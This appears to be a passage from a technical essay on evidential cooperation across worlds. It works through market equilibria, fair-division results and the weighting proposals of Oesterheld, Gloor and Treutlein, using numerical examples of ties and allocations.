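The same allocation maximizes a weighted sum. Let v_ij be buyer i's utility from the whole of good j, and u_i the buyer's total utility. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the u_i. Shifting a small fraction t of good j to buyer i raises log u_i by about t × v_ij/u_i. At the maximum no shift can increase the sum, so only the buyers with the highest v_ij/u_i receive any of good j. This is the rule for assigning worlds to values, with weights w_i = 1/u_i. If every budget is 1, the price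 of good j equals the highest v_ij/u_i. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) also obtains the prices as the multipliers of the maximization, then adapts the market to a bargaining problem in which each buyer must receive more than a given minimum utility.

A buyer's weight is one over their utility, so it falls as they receive more. The market's weights thus restore the feedback that linear utilities remove, while returns stay constant.

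The three worlds can be treated as goods and the two values as buyers, each with a budget of 1. The product of their utilities is largest when each value gets 900. P gets World 1, Q gets World 2, and they share World 3 equally. Both weights are 1/900, so the relative weight is 1, the threshold at which World 3 is tied. Worlds 1 and 2 are priced at 400/900 each, about 0.44, and World 3 at about 1.11. Each buyer spends 0.44 on World 1 or World 2 and the remaining 0.56 on half of World 3. Multiplying P's utility function by ten would leave the allocation and prices unchanged, whereas at equal weights it gave P everything.

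An equilibrium does not always involve a tie. Without World 3, the two values would get 400 each, the weights would again be equal, and nothing would be tied. A tie arises when the best point lies partway along a straight stretch of the frontier, which is common when some good is large. *Matching Markets* adds that the equilibrium utilities and prices are unique, but several allocations may produce them if more than one good is tied.

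Equal budgets ignore who controls each world. Q's supporters get 900 in this market but would have 1,100 without an agreement. Suppose each side's budget is instead the market value of the worlds it controls. At prices of 400, 400 and 1,000 for the three worlds, P's supporters can sell World 2 and buy World 1. Q's supporters then hold Worlds 2 and 3, and the utilities are 400 for P and 1,400 for Q, which is 300 more for each than without an agreement. In both markets the relative weight is 1 and World 3 is tied, but the equal-budget market splits World 3 in half and the second market leaves it all to Q.

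So the budgets contain information that the weights do not, and using them requires people to know more. To find the equal-budget split, the people in World 3 would have to know the sizes and yields of Worlds 1 and 2 as well as their own, because a larger World 1 would give P more and so entitle it to less of World 3.

### Weller's theorem

In a market with equal budgets, nobody envies anyone else's bundle, because everyone could have bought it. Economists call such a division envy-free. In 1985 Weller proved that an envy-free and Pareto optimal division always exists for a cake, meaning any resource whose parts differ and that can be cut anywhere. The proof ties the division to a market with equal incomes and a price for every part of the cake.

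Suppose Ann and Ben divide a cake that runs from 0 to 1. Ann values every part equally, and Ben's value per unit of length at point x is 2x, so each thinks the whole cake is worth 1. If Ben's weight relative to Ann's is L, he gets every part where 2xL exceeds 1, which is the part to the right of c = 1/(2L). Ann's share is worth c to her, and Ben's is worth 1 − c² to him. Neither envies the other as long as both values are at least a half, so c must lie between 0.5 and about 0.71. Any relative weight from about 0.71 to 1 therefore gives a division that is efficient and free of envy.

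The product of their utilities is largest at c ≈ 0.577, with a relative weight of about 0.87. Raising that weight by 1 percent moves the cut by less than 0.006. A weighted sum works well for this cake because Ann's and Ben's relative valuation changes steadily along it, so only one point is ever tied. When everyone values all parts in the same proportions, as in an example Oesterheld gave in 2017, the whole cake is tied at the same weights.

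Ann and Ben each get one connected piece, but Weller's theorem does not guarantee this in general. *Fair Cake Division Under Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2020) notes that some cakes have no division into connected pieces that is both envy-free and Pareto optimal. It also proves that such a division exists when the parts of the cake lie in order of relative value for every pair of people, as they do for Ann and Ben. Worlds have no natural left-to-right order, but with two values they can be ranked by relative yield, so an efficient division needs only one cut.

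### At most n − 1 sharings

Worlds are discrete and can be large, which raises the question of how many of them two or more values must share. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, 2019) studies the same question for objects such as houses and shops, which people can own jointly but would usually prefer not to. It assumes linear utilities that add up across objects. An object with n owners counts as n − 1 sharings.

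In one of their examples, Alice values a farm, a house and a car at 4, 2.5 and 1, and Bob values them at 1.25, 2 and 5. Alice takes the farm, Bob takes the car, and they share the house. This is efficient because the farm is worth 3.2 times as much to Alice as to Bob, the car is worth 0.2 times as much, and the house falls between them at 1.25 times. If the house were worth 25 to Alice, the same division would be inefficient. Bob could give her a tenth of the house for a fifth of the farm, and he would lose 0.2 and gain 0.25, while she would lose 0.8 and gain 2.5. As with worlds, two people can share an object they both want in an efficient division only if their weighted values for it are equal.

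For any division among n people, Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi prove, there is an efficient one that is at least as good for everybody and has at most n − 1 sharings. If the original division was already efficient, everyone's utility stays exactly the same. The proof removes sharings by trade. Suppose P and Q share two worlds equally, each with 100 units of resources:

| | Yield for P | Yield for Q | Units for P before | Units for P after |
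|---|---|---|---|---|
| World X | 1 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| World Y | 3 | 6 | 50 | 33.3 |

P gives Q one unit of Y for every three units of X it receives. Each time, P loses 3 and gains 3 in utility, and Q gains 6 and loses 6, so neither is better or worse off. The trade continues until Q has no X left. P then has all of X and a third of Y, so only Y is still shared, and the utilities are still 200 for P and 400 for Q.

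Longer cycles work in the same way. If P and Q share one world, Q and R share another, and R and P share a third, then P can give resources to Q in the first world, Q to R in the second, and R to P in the third, in amounts that let Q and R break even. If P would lose, reversing the transfers lets P gain or break even. The transfers continue until someone's share of one of the worlds runs out. Each round removes at least one share, so no cycles remain after a finite number of rounds. McKenzie's three countries, which all gained by switching goods together, form the same kind of cycle.

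The bound then follows from counting lines in a network that has a dot for each of the n people and each of the m objects, and a line from each person to every object they own any part of. A cycle of shared objects is a closed loop in this network, and a network with m + n dots and no loops has at most m + n − 1 lines. Every object has at least one line to an owner, which uses m lines, so at most n − 1 are left, and each of these is a sharing.

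No general rule can guarantee fewer than n − 1 shared goods among n people. If three people divide two identical houses fairly, each must get two-thirds of a house, so they have to share both houses. According to *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019), Wilson first applied the technique behind this bound to fair division in 1998.

The bound is also compatible with fairness. An equal-budget market always has an equilibrium, and a reallocation that leaves everyone's utility the same gives another equilibrium. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi conclude that some efficient, envy-free division has at most n − 1 sharings.

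### Ten values and a million worlds

With ten values and a million worlds, any efficient combination of utilities can therefore be achieved with at most nine sharings, so at least 999,991 worlds can each serve a single value. This holds whatever bargaining rule or idea of fairness the parties used to choose the combination.

When the worlds are of similar size, the shared ones make little difference. If each value gets about 100,000 equal worlds, assigning every shared world entirely to one of the values that share it changes any value's total by at most about nine parts in 100,000, provided that the shared worlds have ordinary yields. If valuations are random, there may be no need to share any worlds. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi cite work on random valuations by Dickerson and colleagues, who found that with many goods, giving each one to whoever values it most is very likely to be envy-free.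 In Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi's own tests on real divisions from the website Spliddit, more than half could have been fair and efficient with fewer than n − 1 sharings.

In the three-world example, the bound allows only one world to be shared, but that world is World 3, which has five-sixths of all the resources. Giving all of World 3 to one side instead of splitting it evenly lowers the other side's value from 900 to 400.

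The bound limits how many worlds have to be shared, but people in the other worlds may still be unable to tell from the weights which value to serve. Worlds X and Y are both tied when P has twice Q's weight. After the trade, X serves only P, but the people in X could not have learned this from the weights. In an extreme case, a million identical worlds might each yield the same amount whichever of ten values they serve. At equal weights every world is then tied, although one efficient and fair division gives each value exactly 100,000 whole worlds. The people there could manage without a plan, because if those in each world picked a value at random, each value would get about 100,000 worlds, give or take 300.

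When yields vary continuously, the chance that two worlds have exactly the same relative yield for two values is zero, so no two values share more than one world. But a small change in weights can still reassign many nearly tied worlds. In the mixed population from the trade calculation, where the yields in half of the worlds were almost equal, a 1 percent rise in P's weight moved about a third of that half from Q to P, though the two values shared at most one world before the change and at most one after.

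Splitting a world may also reduce its value, for example if projects work better at full scale. In a case that Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi describe, two people with identical valuations divide one good worth 1 and another worth somewhat more. Suppose the second is worth 1.2 and loses a fifth of its value when shared. Envy-freeness requires equal utilities, which forces them to share the better good, and each then gets at most 0.98. Both would do better if one took the good worth 1 and the other took the good worth 1.2, but the first would then envy the second, so no division is both efficient and envy-free.

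If World 3 had the same loss, an even split would give P and Q only 800 each. The people there could instead toss a coin and devote the whole world to the winner, which gives each side an expected 900 and requires no contact with anyone else. Because values are linear, the toss is better for both sides before the result is known. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi think lotteries suit low-value items such as places on a course, and doubt that two siblings would accept one to decide who gets a house.

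## 2017: Oesterheld's compromise utility function and the cake that weights cannot divide

Agents in separate worlds cannot look at market prices or talk to each other, so each has to work out alone which weights the others will use. In 2017, Oesterheld took up this problem and argued that the weights in the compromise utility function should be impartial. He also described a cake in two flavours for which, he acknowledged, no weights reliably leave everybody better off.

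### One sum for everyone

When players own different things and have different tastes, a player who sends another a slice of strawberry cake cannot tell how much vanilla she should then expect to receive. Evidential decision theory has an answer in principle, but nobody can assign the probabilities it needs. Oesterheld therefore uses a simpler criterion, much as game theorists work with equilibria instead of each player's expected utilities. Each agent adopts a compromise utility function and treats her choice as evidence that similar agents choose the same one.

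By a version of Harsanyi's theorem, a compromise utility function that respects unanimous preferences must be a weighted sum. If the values are additively separable, each agent can maximize her own part of the sum without a joint plan. This is useful because agents who know different things about the multiverse will not all arrive at the same plan. Oesterheld thinks they are especially likely to choose differently when several plans tie in compromise utility.

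### Why not favour one's own value?

An agent could join the compromise and still give her own value extra weight. Oesterheld objects that similar agents would then do the same for theirs, and that they would all miss possible gains. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions must each choose between x units of utility for themselves and x + ε for the other. If both give, each gets x + ε. If both count their own utility as worth 10 percent more, they refuse whenever ε is less than a tenth of x. With x = 100 and ε = 5, each compares 110 with 105 and keeps her 100, when both could have had 105. Since the two would still be maximizing different functions, he argues, they could keep trading until their functions agreed.

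Oesterheld was only moderately confident that biased weights are always wasteful, and he had no proof. Treutlein later proved it for smooth frontiers, but he expects slightly different weights to do no harm where the frontier has a kink.

The argument depends on both agents facing the same choice. In the three-world example, suppose World 3 yielded 1.005 for P instead of 1. Equal weights would then send all 1,000 of its units to P, so P would gain 1,005 and Q would lose 1,000, and Q's supporters would have no matching opportunity to gain in return. The trades a mildly biased agent refuses are nearly tied, so they add little to the total but move a lot from one side to the other.

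A small bias can therefore be a safeguard that sacrifices little value. If each side in the original three worlds, at equal weights, counts its own value 10 percent extra in the worlds it controls, World 1 still goes to P, because 4 is more than 1.1, and World 2 still goes to Q. World 3 is no longer a tie and stays with Q, since its supporters now compare 1.1 with 1. The result is 400 for P and 1,400 for Q, a gain of 300 each. The allocation still jumps, but now when P's relative weight is 1.1.

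The same bias works in the mixed population from the trade calculation, where half the worlds differ widely in relative yield and half hardly differ. If each side controls a random half of each kind, a 10 percent bias lowers both sides' gain factor at equal weights from 1.205 to 1.203, a loss of a little over 1 percent of the gain. Without the bias, setting P's weight 1 percent too high gave factors of 1.53 for P and 0.88 for Q. With the bias, the same error gives about 1.21 and 1.20, so it hardly affects either side.

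Another reason to discount other people's values is that an agent's own choice may be only weak evidence of what others will choose. Oesterheld's argument assumes that the agents' choices match perfectly. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), considers a universe with many makers of paperclips and many makers of staples, in which an agent who follows the deal makes others only somewhat more likely to follow it. A paperclip maker raises that chance by 20 percentage points for other paperclip makers and by 10 points for staple makers, and the same holds for staple makers with the roles reversed. Almost all of a paperclip maker's loss from helping comes from the 20-point effect, because the agents who share her value will also put less into making paperclips.

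Finnveden multiplies the amounts each side can give per unit of its own loss, then multiplies by the two ratios of influence (here a half each). A deal can benefit both sides if the result is more than 1. In his example, a paperclip maker can make six staples for the cost of one paperclip, and a staple maker can make one paperclip for the cost of one staple, which gives 6 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. For the trade of x against x + ε, the same ratios require the recipient to get more than twice what the giver loses, so an agent in that position who refuses trades with smaller gains is not being greedy.

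### Weights that give equal gains

An impartial sum requires a definition of impartiality. Oesterheld rejects plain equal weights because the result depends on the scale of each utility function. A common remedy, range normalization, rescales every function so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. He considers this unfair to anyone who contributes a lot. For example, a millionaire who compromises with a beggar on these terms spends half her money on the beggar's wishes and gets little back.

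The method can also treat equals unfairly. He imagines one agent who cares almost entirely about a rarely attainable outcome, and another who sorts outcomes into good and bad and can usually influence which occurs. After rescaling, most decisions are worth a tiny fraction of a unit to the first agent and a large fraction to the second, so the sum nearly always favours the second. An agent who can foresee this disadvantage has no reason to join. And if someone adopts the method because she knows it suits her, her choice is little evidence of what the people it hurts will do.

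Oesterheld proposes instead to choose the weights so that every value has the same expected gain from the compromise. That gain is the value's expected utility if all the agents adopt the weighted sum, minus its expected utility if none do. He notes that the comparison should perhaps be with the case in which only one agent stays out. An agent who knows that others with her value have already joined may also gain nothing by joining, so he thinks gains should probably be proportional to the resources behind each value.

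In the three-world example, any relative weight for P between 0.25 and 1 gives both values an equal gain of 300. But if gains had to be proportional to the units each side controls, Q's gain would be eleven times P's, because P's supporters control only 100 of the 1,200 units. The outcome would then be about 133 for P and 1,467 for Q. That point lies on the stretch of the frontier where World 1 is tied, so the weight must be exactly 0.25. The people in World 1 must also spend a third of their units on P, and the weight does not determine that split.

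Oesterheld concedes that equal gains still require a common scale of utility. He thinks a mistake about the scale does less harm here than in an unweighted sum, because it changes how the parties share the gains but still leaves everyone with some.

### Three players and two flavours

Oesterheld's "superrational cake cutting" example has three players who make decisions in similar ways. They know one another's tastes and may send each other any amount of cake, but they cannot communicate. Each player's utility is linear in the cake they eat.

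| | Utility per strawberry cake | Utility per vanilla cake | Owns at the start | Utility at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 |
| Player 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla | 3 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 1 |

In this example, the cakes correspond to worlds and the players' tastes to yields. Oesterheld points out that everyone would be better off if player 1 had one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 had one strawberry, and player 3 had two vanilla, which gives utilities of 5, 4 and 2. The players can do better still if player 1 trades the strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes. Player 1's utility then rises to 6, while player 3's stays at 2 because player 3 likes both flavours equally.

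The two outcomes also differ in who has to send cake. In the first, player 1 can keep both cakes and receive another from player 2 without sending any. In the second, player 3 doesn't have to send any. Many other divisions would benefit all three players, and nothing in the problem singles one out.

Oesterheld claims that weights can't single one out either. Whatever the weights, unless there is a tie, all of each flavour goes to the player with the highest weighted utility for it. At least one of the three players therefore gets no cake, although each had some to begin with. With equal weights, player 1 gets all the vanilla and player 2 all the strawberry, for utilities of 8, 8 and 0. Range normalization gives the same result.

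He is right about weights alone, but his exception for ties applies to the outcome 6, 4, 2, which does maximize a weighted sum. Players 1 and 3 both get vanilla, so their weighted utilities for it must be equal, which makes player 3's weight twice player 1's. Players 2 and 3 both get strawberry, so player 3's weight must also be four times player 2's. The weights must therefore be in the ratio 2 : 1 : 4.

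| Weights of players 1, 2 and 3 | Vanilla goes to | Strawberry goes to | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 : 3.96 | player 1 | player 2 | 8, 8, 0 |
| 2 : 1 : 4 | player 1 or 3 | player 2 or 3 | not determined |
| 2 : 1 : 4.04 | player 3 | player 3 | 0, 0, 6 |

With weights of 2 : 1 : 4, each cake adds 4 to the weighted sum if it goes to either of the two players the table lists for it. The outcomes (6, 4, 2), (8, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 6) all total 24, so even the right weights give the same total to a good deal for everyone and to two very bad ones.

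The players could adopt a convention of splitting each tied cake evenly among those who tie for it. Their utilities would then be 4, 4 and 3, and all three would gain. For all three to gain equally, player 1 must get four-sevenths of the vanilla, player 2 four-sevenths of the strawberry, and player 3 the rest. Each then gains 1.57. If player 2's utilities were multiplied by ten, the equal-gains division would give player 2 an extra 0.18 in the original units and the other two an extra 1.80 each. Player 2 could reasonably object, but all three would still gain, as Oesterheld expected.

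Splitting evenly does not always solve the problem. In World 3 it would leave Q with 900, 200 less than without an agreement. The convention also applies only if everybody has the weights exactly right, since an error of 1 percent in player 3's weight leaves somebody with nothing.

One tie can be enough. With weights of 1 : 1 : 2, all the strawberry goes to player 2 and only vanilla is tied. If player 1 gets two and a half of the four vanilla cakes, the utilities are 5, 8 and 1.5. By the n − 1 bound, three players never need to share more than two flavours, but here they must share at least one.

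### The continuity conjecture

After the cake example, Oesterheld suspected that, if there are gains from trade, the main condition for suitable weights to exist is continuity. This means that a small change in the weights must produce only a small change in each value's expected utility.

He gave no proof, but for two values the reasoning is short. If P's relative weight is close to zero, Q gets nearly everything and gains more than P. If the weight is very large, P gains more. So if the difference between the gains changes continuously with the weight, the gains are equal at some weight in between. They cannot both be losses there, because staying out would then be better for both, and maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights gives a Pareto optimal outcome.

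The cake example violates the continuity condition. As player 3's weight passes 4, player 3's utility jumps from 0 to 6, and no weight reliably gives a value in between. Continuity is not strictly necessary for equal gains, though. The three-worlds example also has jumps, but one of its corners happens to give equal gains.

Oesterheld limits his negative result to players who already know how much cake each of them owns. Uncertainty about this may well restore continuity, and so may imprecise estimates of the weights. Suppose there are many copies of the cake problem, and the players in each copy estimate player 3's weight with an independent error of about 5 percent. If the typical estimate is correct, the players in half the copies send their cakes to player 3, and the average utilities are 4, 4 and 3. If the typical estimate is 1 percent too high, the averages are about 3.4, 3.4 and 3.5,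 and all three players are still better off than at the start. But as with errors about yields, agents who think alike cannot count on their errors being independent.

An agent who has to guess the weights also needs the expected utilities to change slowly as well as continuously. The continuum of worlds with a spread of only 0.01 satisfies continuity, and suitable weights exist there, but a 1 percent error in them moves about a third of the worlds.

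### Fixing the weights before the flavour

Whether weights seem fair can depend on when the agents choose them. In Oesterheld's "remote-controlled cake maker", agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the reverse preference. On day one they know that on day two each will control a distant machine that makes only one flavour, but they do not know which flavour. Each agent will be able to press one of two buttons, either to receive cake or to send 20 percent more cake to the other agent. They cannot communicate, but their reasoning about such problems matches perfectly.

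Before the agents know the flavour, their positions are symmetrical and equal weights seem fair. On day two the machine turns out to make vanilla. With equal weights, a cake counts for 1 if agent 1 gets it and 2 if agent 2 does, so agent 1 presses the button that sends 1.2 cakes to agent 2, and agent 2 keeps one. Agent 2 ends up with all 2.2 cakes and agent 1 with none, though agent 1 could have had one by ignoring the arrangement.

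Let L be agent 1's weight divided by agent 2's. Once both know the cake is vanilla, agent 1 compares L (keeping one cake) with 1.2 × 2 (sending the larger amount) and sends it if L is below 2.4. Agent 2 compares 2 with 1.2 × L and sends it if L is above 1.67. Both send cake, and both gain, only when L is between 1.67 and 2.4. The width of this range depends on the 20 percent bonus. A 1 percent bonus would narrow it to between 1.98 and 2.02, and with no bonus only L = 2 would remain, where both agents are indifferent. Oesterheld suggests 2 as the more natural weight on day two, and notes that variance normalization, another way of rescaling utilities, would choose it.

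The next table gives the utilities of agents 1 and 2 for each flavour. The last column is for the case where the two flavours are equally likely.

| Relative weight L of agent 1 | If strawberry | If vanilla | Expected on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| no agreement | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| below 0.42 | 0 and 2.2 | 0 and 4.4 | 0 and 3.3 |
| 0.42 to 0.6 | 2.4 and 1.2 | 0 and 4.4 | 1.2 and 2.8 |
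| 0.6 to 1.67 | 4.4 and 0 | 0 and 4.4 | 2.2 and 2.2 |
| 1.67 to 2.4 | 4.4 and 0 | 1.2 and 2.4 | 2.8 and 1.2 |
| above 2.4 | 4.4 and 0 | 2.2 and 0 | 3.3 and 0 |

On day one, both agents gain only if L is between 0.6 and 1.67. If the flavour turns out to be vanilla, both gain only if L is between 1.67 and 2.4, and if it is strawberry, only if L is between 0.42 and 0.6. These ranges meet at their ends but don't overlap, so any weight that both agents would welcome on day one will leave one of them with regrets on day two.

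Oesterheld replies that they should stick to the equal weights. Before learning the flavour, each agent expects 2.2 from keeping them fixed. If they plan to choose new weights on day two that give both a gain, each expects 1.8. So both expect more if they commit on day one, even though one of them will end up with nothing. This is an example of updatelessness, the policy of acting on the plan one would have chosen before learning one's own situation. The coin toss for World 3 followed the same logic, since both sides preferred it beforehand and one of them lost.

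Oesterheld doubted that the issue would come up much between worlds. An agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of what agents elsewhere can do, and whom that benefits, to revise the weights considerably. A weight that is bad for her values in one world may be good for them in others. He added that information that could shift the weights is potentially harmful, and that it would be important to persuade cooperators to become updateless before they encounter it.

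Oesterheld's reassurance fits worlds whose yields differ widely. It is less convincing where yields are nearly tied, because a 1 or 2 percent shift in the weights is enough to change the allocation there, and an agent needs to learn very little to justify one that small.

### Gloor's procedure

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, also published two blog posts by Lukas Gloor about the proposal, *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* (2017) and *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (January 2018). MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality, Oesterheld's name for what later writers call evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Gloor called his remarks highly speculative and was not convinced that the idea has strong practical implications.

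In the first post, Gloor describes cooperation as a division of labour. An agent should consider everything that the cooperators' values favour and do whatever she has a comparative advantage in, rather than work on the top priority of her own value. She helps whichever value she can benefit most and expects whoever can best benefit her own value to help it, even if they are not the people she helps.

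His ideal procedure has three steps. The agent sets up a weighted sum of the cooperators' values, chooses the weights so that everyone expects the same gain if all adopt them, perhaps adjusted for power, and then maximizes the sum. Gloor considers the second step extremely complicated and tells human readers not to try it. In his sketch, even an approximation would require ranking the promising projects for each value in every kind of world, and adjusting those projects wherever several values would prefer a compromise version. One would then set initial weights based on how common and how influential each value's supporters are, predict what these partly irrational people would actually do, add up the results for each value, and correct the weights until the gains were roughly equal.

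With linear values, the planner's final adjustments to the weights may never settle. In the cake problem, player 3 gets nothing at a weight of 3.96, so the planner raises the weight. At 4.04 player 3 gets everything, so the planner lowers it again. Following Gloor's instruction to predict what fallible agents will do could help, because independent mistakes smooth out the jumps in the allocation.

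For people, he suggests a much simpler approach. They should consider only values they can observe on Earth, weight them roughly by number of supporters, and give extra weight to any that keep losing out. If several projects might plausibly be their comparative advantage, they should choose among them at random, in proportion to the weights. This rule is for ties and near-ties, and it replaces a jump between corners with a gradual change in the odds. Gloor warns that the gains shrink or disappear if people would abandon their commitment after an unwelcome result.

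Oesterheld is sceptical about updatelessness for humans. He gives the case of two brothers sharing a pizza, one hungrier than the other. Before knowing who would be hungrier, both might have agreed that the hungrier one should get more, so perhaps the other should now accept less than half. In the cooperation between worlds, however, he sees no real earlier point at which people were ignorant in this way. Even someone who has thought little about it probably has a rough idea whether an updateless compromise would favour her value. If she commits because she expects to win, she cannot take that as evidence that people who expect to lose will commit too.

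This is one form of a more general mistake he calls superrationalizing, in which someone follows a different rule from the one she thinks she follows. Supporters of a popular value may decide that a crude estimate of the weights is good enough without noticing that they think so because it suits them. Supporters of a less popular value lack that motive, so they will not settle for the same estimate. The temptation is hard to detect when worlds are nearly tied. Someone can round a relative weight of 0.99 up to 1.01 in good faith, which is enough to reassign World 3.

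Partly for this reason, Gloor tentatively considers trades based on comparative advantage riskier than work on priorities that several values share. An agent's comparative advantage may lie in something worthless or even harmful by its own values, so the agent loses by acting on it if the others do not reciprocate. Suppose Q's supporters give World 1 to P, but P's supporters keep World 2. Q then gets 1,000 instead of 1,100. Now suppose World 1 also offers a project that yields 0.9 for Q and 2 for P per unit, and World 2 offers its mirror image. If only Q's supporters choose the shared project, they lose 10 instead of 100. If both sides choose it, each gains 190, compared with 300 from the full swap. An equally weighted sum rules out the shared project because it yields a total of 2.9 per unit, less than the 4 from the swap. The sum does not account for the chance that the other side fails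 to reciprocate.

Gloor still thinks that comparative advantage can produce particularly large gains, and that careful reasoners might use it well enough. He adds that falling back on shared priorities would be bad for values that have few priorities in common with the others.

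## 2018 to 2023: Treutlein's bargaining model and what flat frontiers do to it

Oesterheld had no proof that everyone should use the same weights, and his way of choosing them could fail when the allocation jumps. Treutlein took up both problems in a paper drafted in 2018 and published in July 2023. He treats the compromise as a bargaining problem in which each player is a civilization in its own world. Each player can produce certain combinations of utilities for all the players. Because utilities are additively separable, the group can reach any sum of one such combination from each player.

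Treutlein admits that his bargaining model is imperfect because nobody actually bargains between worlds. He uses it because evidential reasoning leaves the terms of the deal open. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defined a dependency equilibrium as a set of beliefs about everyone's actions in which each person's action is the best one, given what it indicates about the others. Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's to show that every outcome at least as good for all players as not cooperating is such an equilibrium. The players therefore need some other reason to expect one particular deal. Treutlein hopes that similar agents would independently think of a solution that follows from a few simple axioms.

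### Equal slopes

Treutlein shows that a shared weighted sum gives a Pareto optimal result, and also proves a partial converse. If the boundary of each player's feasible set is smooth and two players use weights in different proportions, the result is not Pareto optimal.

With two values, a player who maximizes a weighted sum chooses the point where the slope of her own smooth frontier matches her weights, so players with different weights end up at different slopes. Suppose people in one world can gain 2 units of Q by giving up 1 of P, while in another world the rate is one for one. If the first world gives up 1 unit of P for 2 of Q, and the second gives up 1.5 of Q for 1.5 of P, the total of each value rises by 0.5.

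Treutlein's formal proof goes in the opposite direction, starting from a Pareto optimal total, which must maximize some weighted sum. By separability, each player's contribution maximizes that same sum over the contributions the player can make. A smooth boundary has only one perpendicular direction at each point, and that direction determines the weights up to scale, so all the players must have been using the same weights, up to scale.

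The loss from using different weights in different worlds can be small. Suppose each of two worlds has one unit of resources, and each value's utility in a world is the square root of what it receives there. If the first world uses equal weights and the second gives P twice Q's weight, the totals are about 1.60 for P and 1.15 for Q. If both worlds had given P about 1.39 times Q's weight, each value would have had 1.3 percent more. If the two worlds' relative weights differ by only 1 percent, the loss is about three parts in a million.

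Linear values do not satisfy the theorem's condition. World 1's frontier is a straight line from 400 for P to 100 for Q, and the weighted sum is highest at P's end for any relative weight L on P above 0.25. In World 2, it is highest at Q's end for any L below 4. The people in the two worlds therefore need not use similar weights. If those in World 1 use L = 0.5 and those in World 2 use L = 2, World 1 serves P and World 2 serves Q, just as if both had used L = 1.

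The outcome is efficient whether the people in World 3 adopt a weight of 0.5 or 2. At 0.5 they give 1,000 units to Q, and at 2 they give them to P, so a disagreement about weights can still decide where five-sixths of the resources go.

Waste appears only when no single weight fits all the choices, which happens when a world serving P has a higher threshold than a world serving Q. If World 2 used L = 5 and World 3 used L = 0.5, World 2 would serve P and World 3 would serve Q. With World 1 also serving P, the totals would be 500 for P and 1,000 for Q. If World 2 instead served Q and World 3 gave 100 of its units to P, P would stay at 500 and Q would rise to 1,300.

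Different weights can even help. If one copy of World 3 uses a weight of 0.9 and another uses 1.1, the first serves Q, the second serves P, and each value gets 1,000. This outcome is efficient and divides the total evenly, whereas a shared weight of exactly 1 would leave the division undetermined.

### Independent choices on a flat stretch

Treutlein also gives an example in which players agree on the final utilities but can still fail to coordinate on how to produce them. Two players can each produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, including pairs with a negative number, and both get 0 without a deal. They agree that each should end up with 1. This happens if both choose (0.5, 0.5), or if one chooses (2, −1) and the other (−1, 2). But if player 1 chooses (2, −1) and player 2 chooses (0.5, 0.5), the total is (2.5, −0.5), and player 2 is worse off than with no deal.

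Players who follow different plans for reaching the agreed outcome may miss the agreed division, but Treutlein concludes that the result is still Pareto optimal. The agreed outcome maximizes some weighted sum, so each player's contribution under any such plan maximizes that player's part of the sum. A mixture of plans therefore has the same weighted total as the agreed outcome. This guarantee depends on separability. Without it, two civilizations that want the same theorem proved once may prove it twice or not at all.

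In this example Treutlein assumes that both players get 0 without a deal. Supporters in ordinary worlds that serve both values equally well would gain nothing by agreeing, so a tie can threaten a worthwhile deal only if the gains come from somewhere else. Suppose P's supporters control half of World 3 and Q's supporters control the other half, 500 units each. Without a deal, each value gets 600. The swap between Worlds 1 and 2 adds 300 to each, so each gets 900 with a deal. The supporters could reach that outcome if each side kept its half for its own value, if both split their halves evenly between the values, or if they exchanged halves.

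| What P's supporters do with their half | What Q's supporters do with theirs | Utility of P | Utility of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep it for P | keep it for Q | 900 | 900 |
| keep it for P | split it evenly | 1,150 | 650 |
| keep it for P | give it to P | 1,400 | 400 |
| give it to Q | keep it for Q | 400 | 1,400 |

Every row adds up to 1,800. Keeping and splitting are the two obvious plans, and if one side keeps while the other splits, the worse-off side still gets 650, compared with 600 without a deal. The damage comes from exchanging halves. Someone who had learned to see cooperation as serving the other side's value whenever this doesn't lower the total might well adopt that plan, even though it seems pointless.

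Treutlein proves that the problem cannot arise if the joint feasible set is strictly convex, meaning its boundary has no straight pieces. Suppose two different plans led to the same total. By the previous result, a mixture of the two would reach a different point on the frontier. Every point on the line between that point and the agreed total would maximize the same weighted sum, so the whole line would lie on the frontier, which contradicts strict convexity.

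With linear values and finitely many worlds, the frontier consists entirely of straight pieces, so the condition fails. But the condition is stricter than necessary. In the original three-world example, there is only one way to produce the total at the corner where P has 400 and Q has 1,400.

### Whether exact ties are unlikely

Treutlein does not expect much trouble from this. Even with several possible plans, one may stand out as the simplest, like (0.5, 0.5) in his example. He also thinks exact ties are very unlikely, because a tie requires both players' frontiers to have straight pieces with exactly the same slope. A frontier can have at most countably many straight pieces, while slopes can take any value in a continuous range. He says he has not formalized this argument.

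That is convincing if each world's slope is a separate random draw, but there are reasons to doubt that it is. Agents who cooperate because their minds are alike may also have similar planets and tools, and so similar yields. The ratio between some yields may also be the same everywhere for physical reasons. For example, if P and Q want different kinds of computation, the number of computations of one kind that a society must give up to run one more of the other may depend on the computations and hardly at all on where they run.

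Treutlein's later model has many identical worlds. He sorts civilizations into a finite number of types, defined by both their values and what they can do for the values of others. Civilizations of the same type have the same frontier, and he assumes that they make the same choice because they have the same information. This assumption coordinates choices within a type, but not between two types with the same relative yields, such as the two halves of World 3.

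Similarity has limited use here, because if the people in a million tied worlds choose alike, all million worlds may go to P. Choosing at random still works because, as Treutlein notes, random devices in separate universes would naturally be independent. But the people would need to settle on the same odds.

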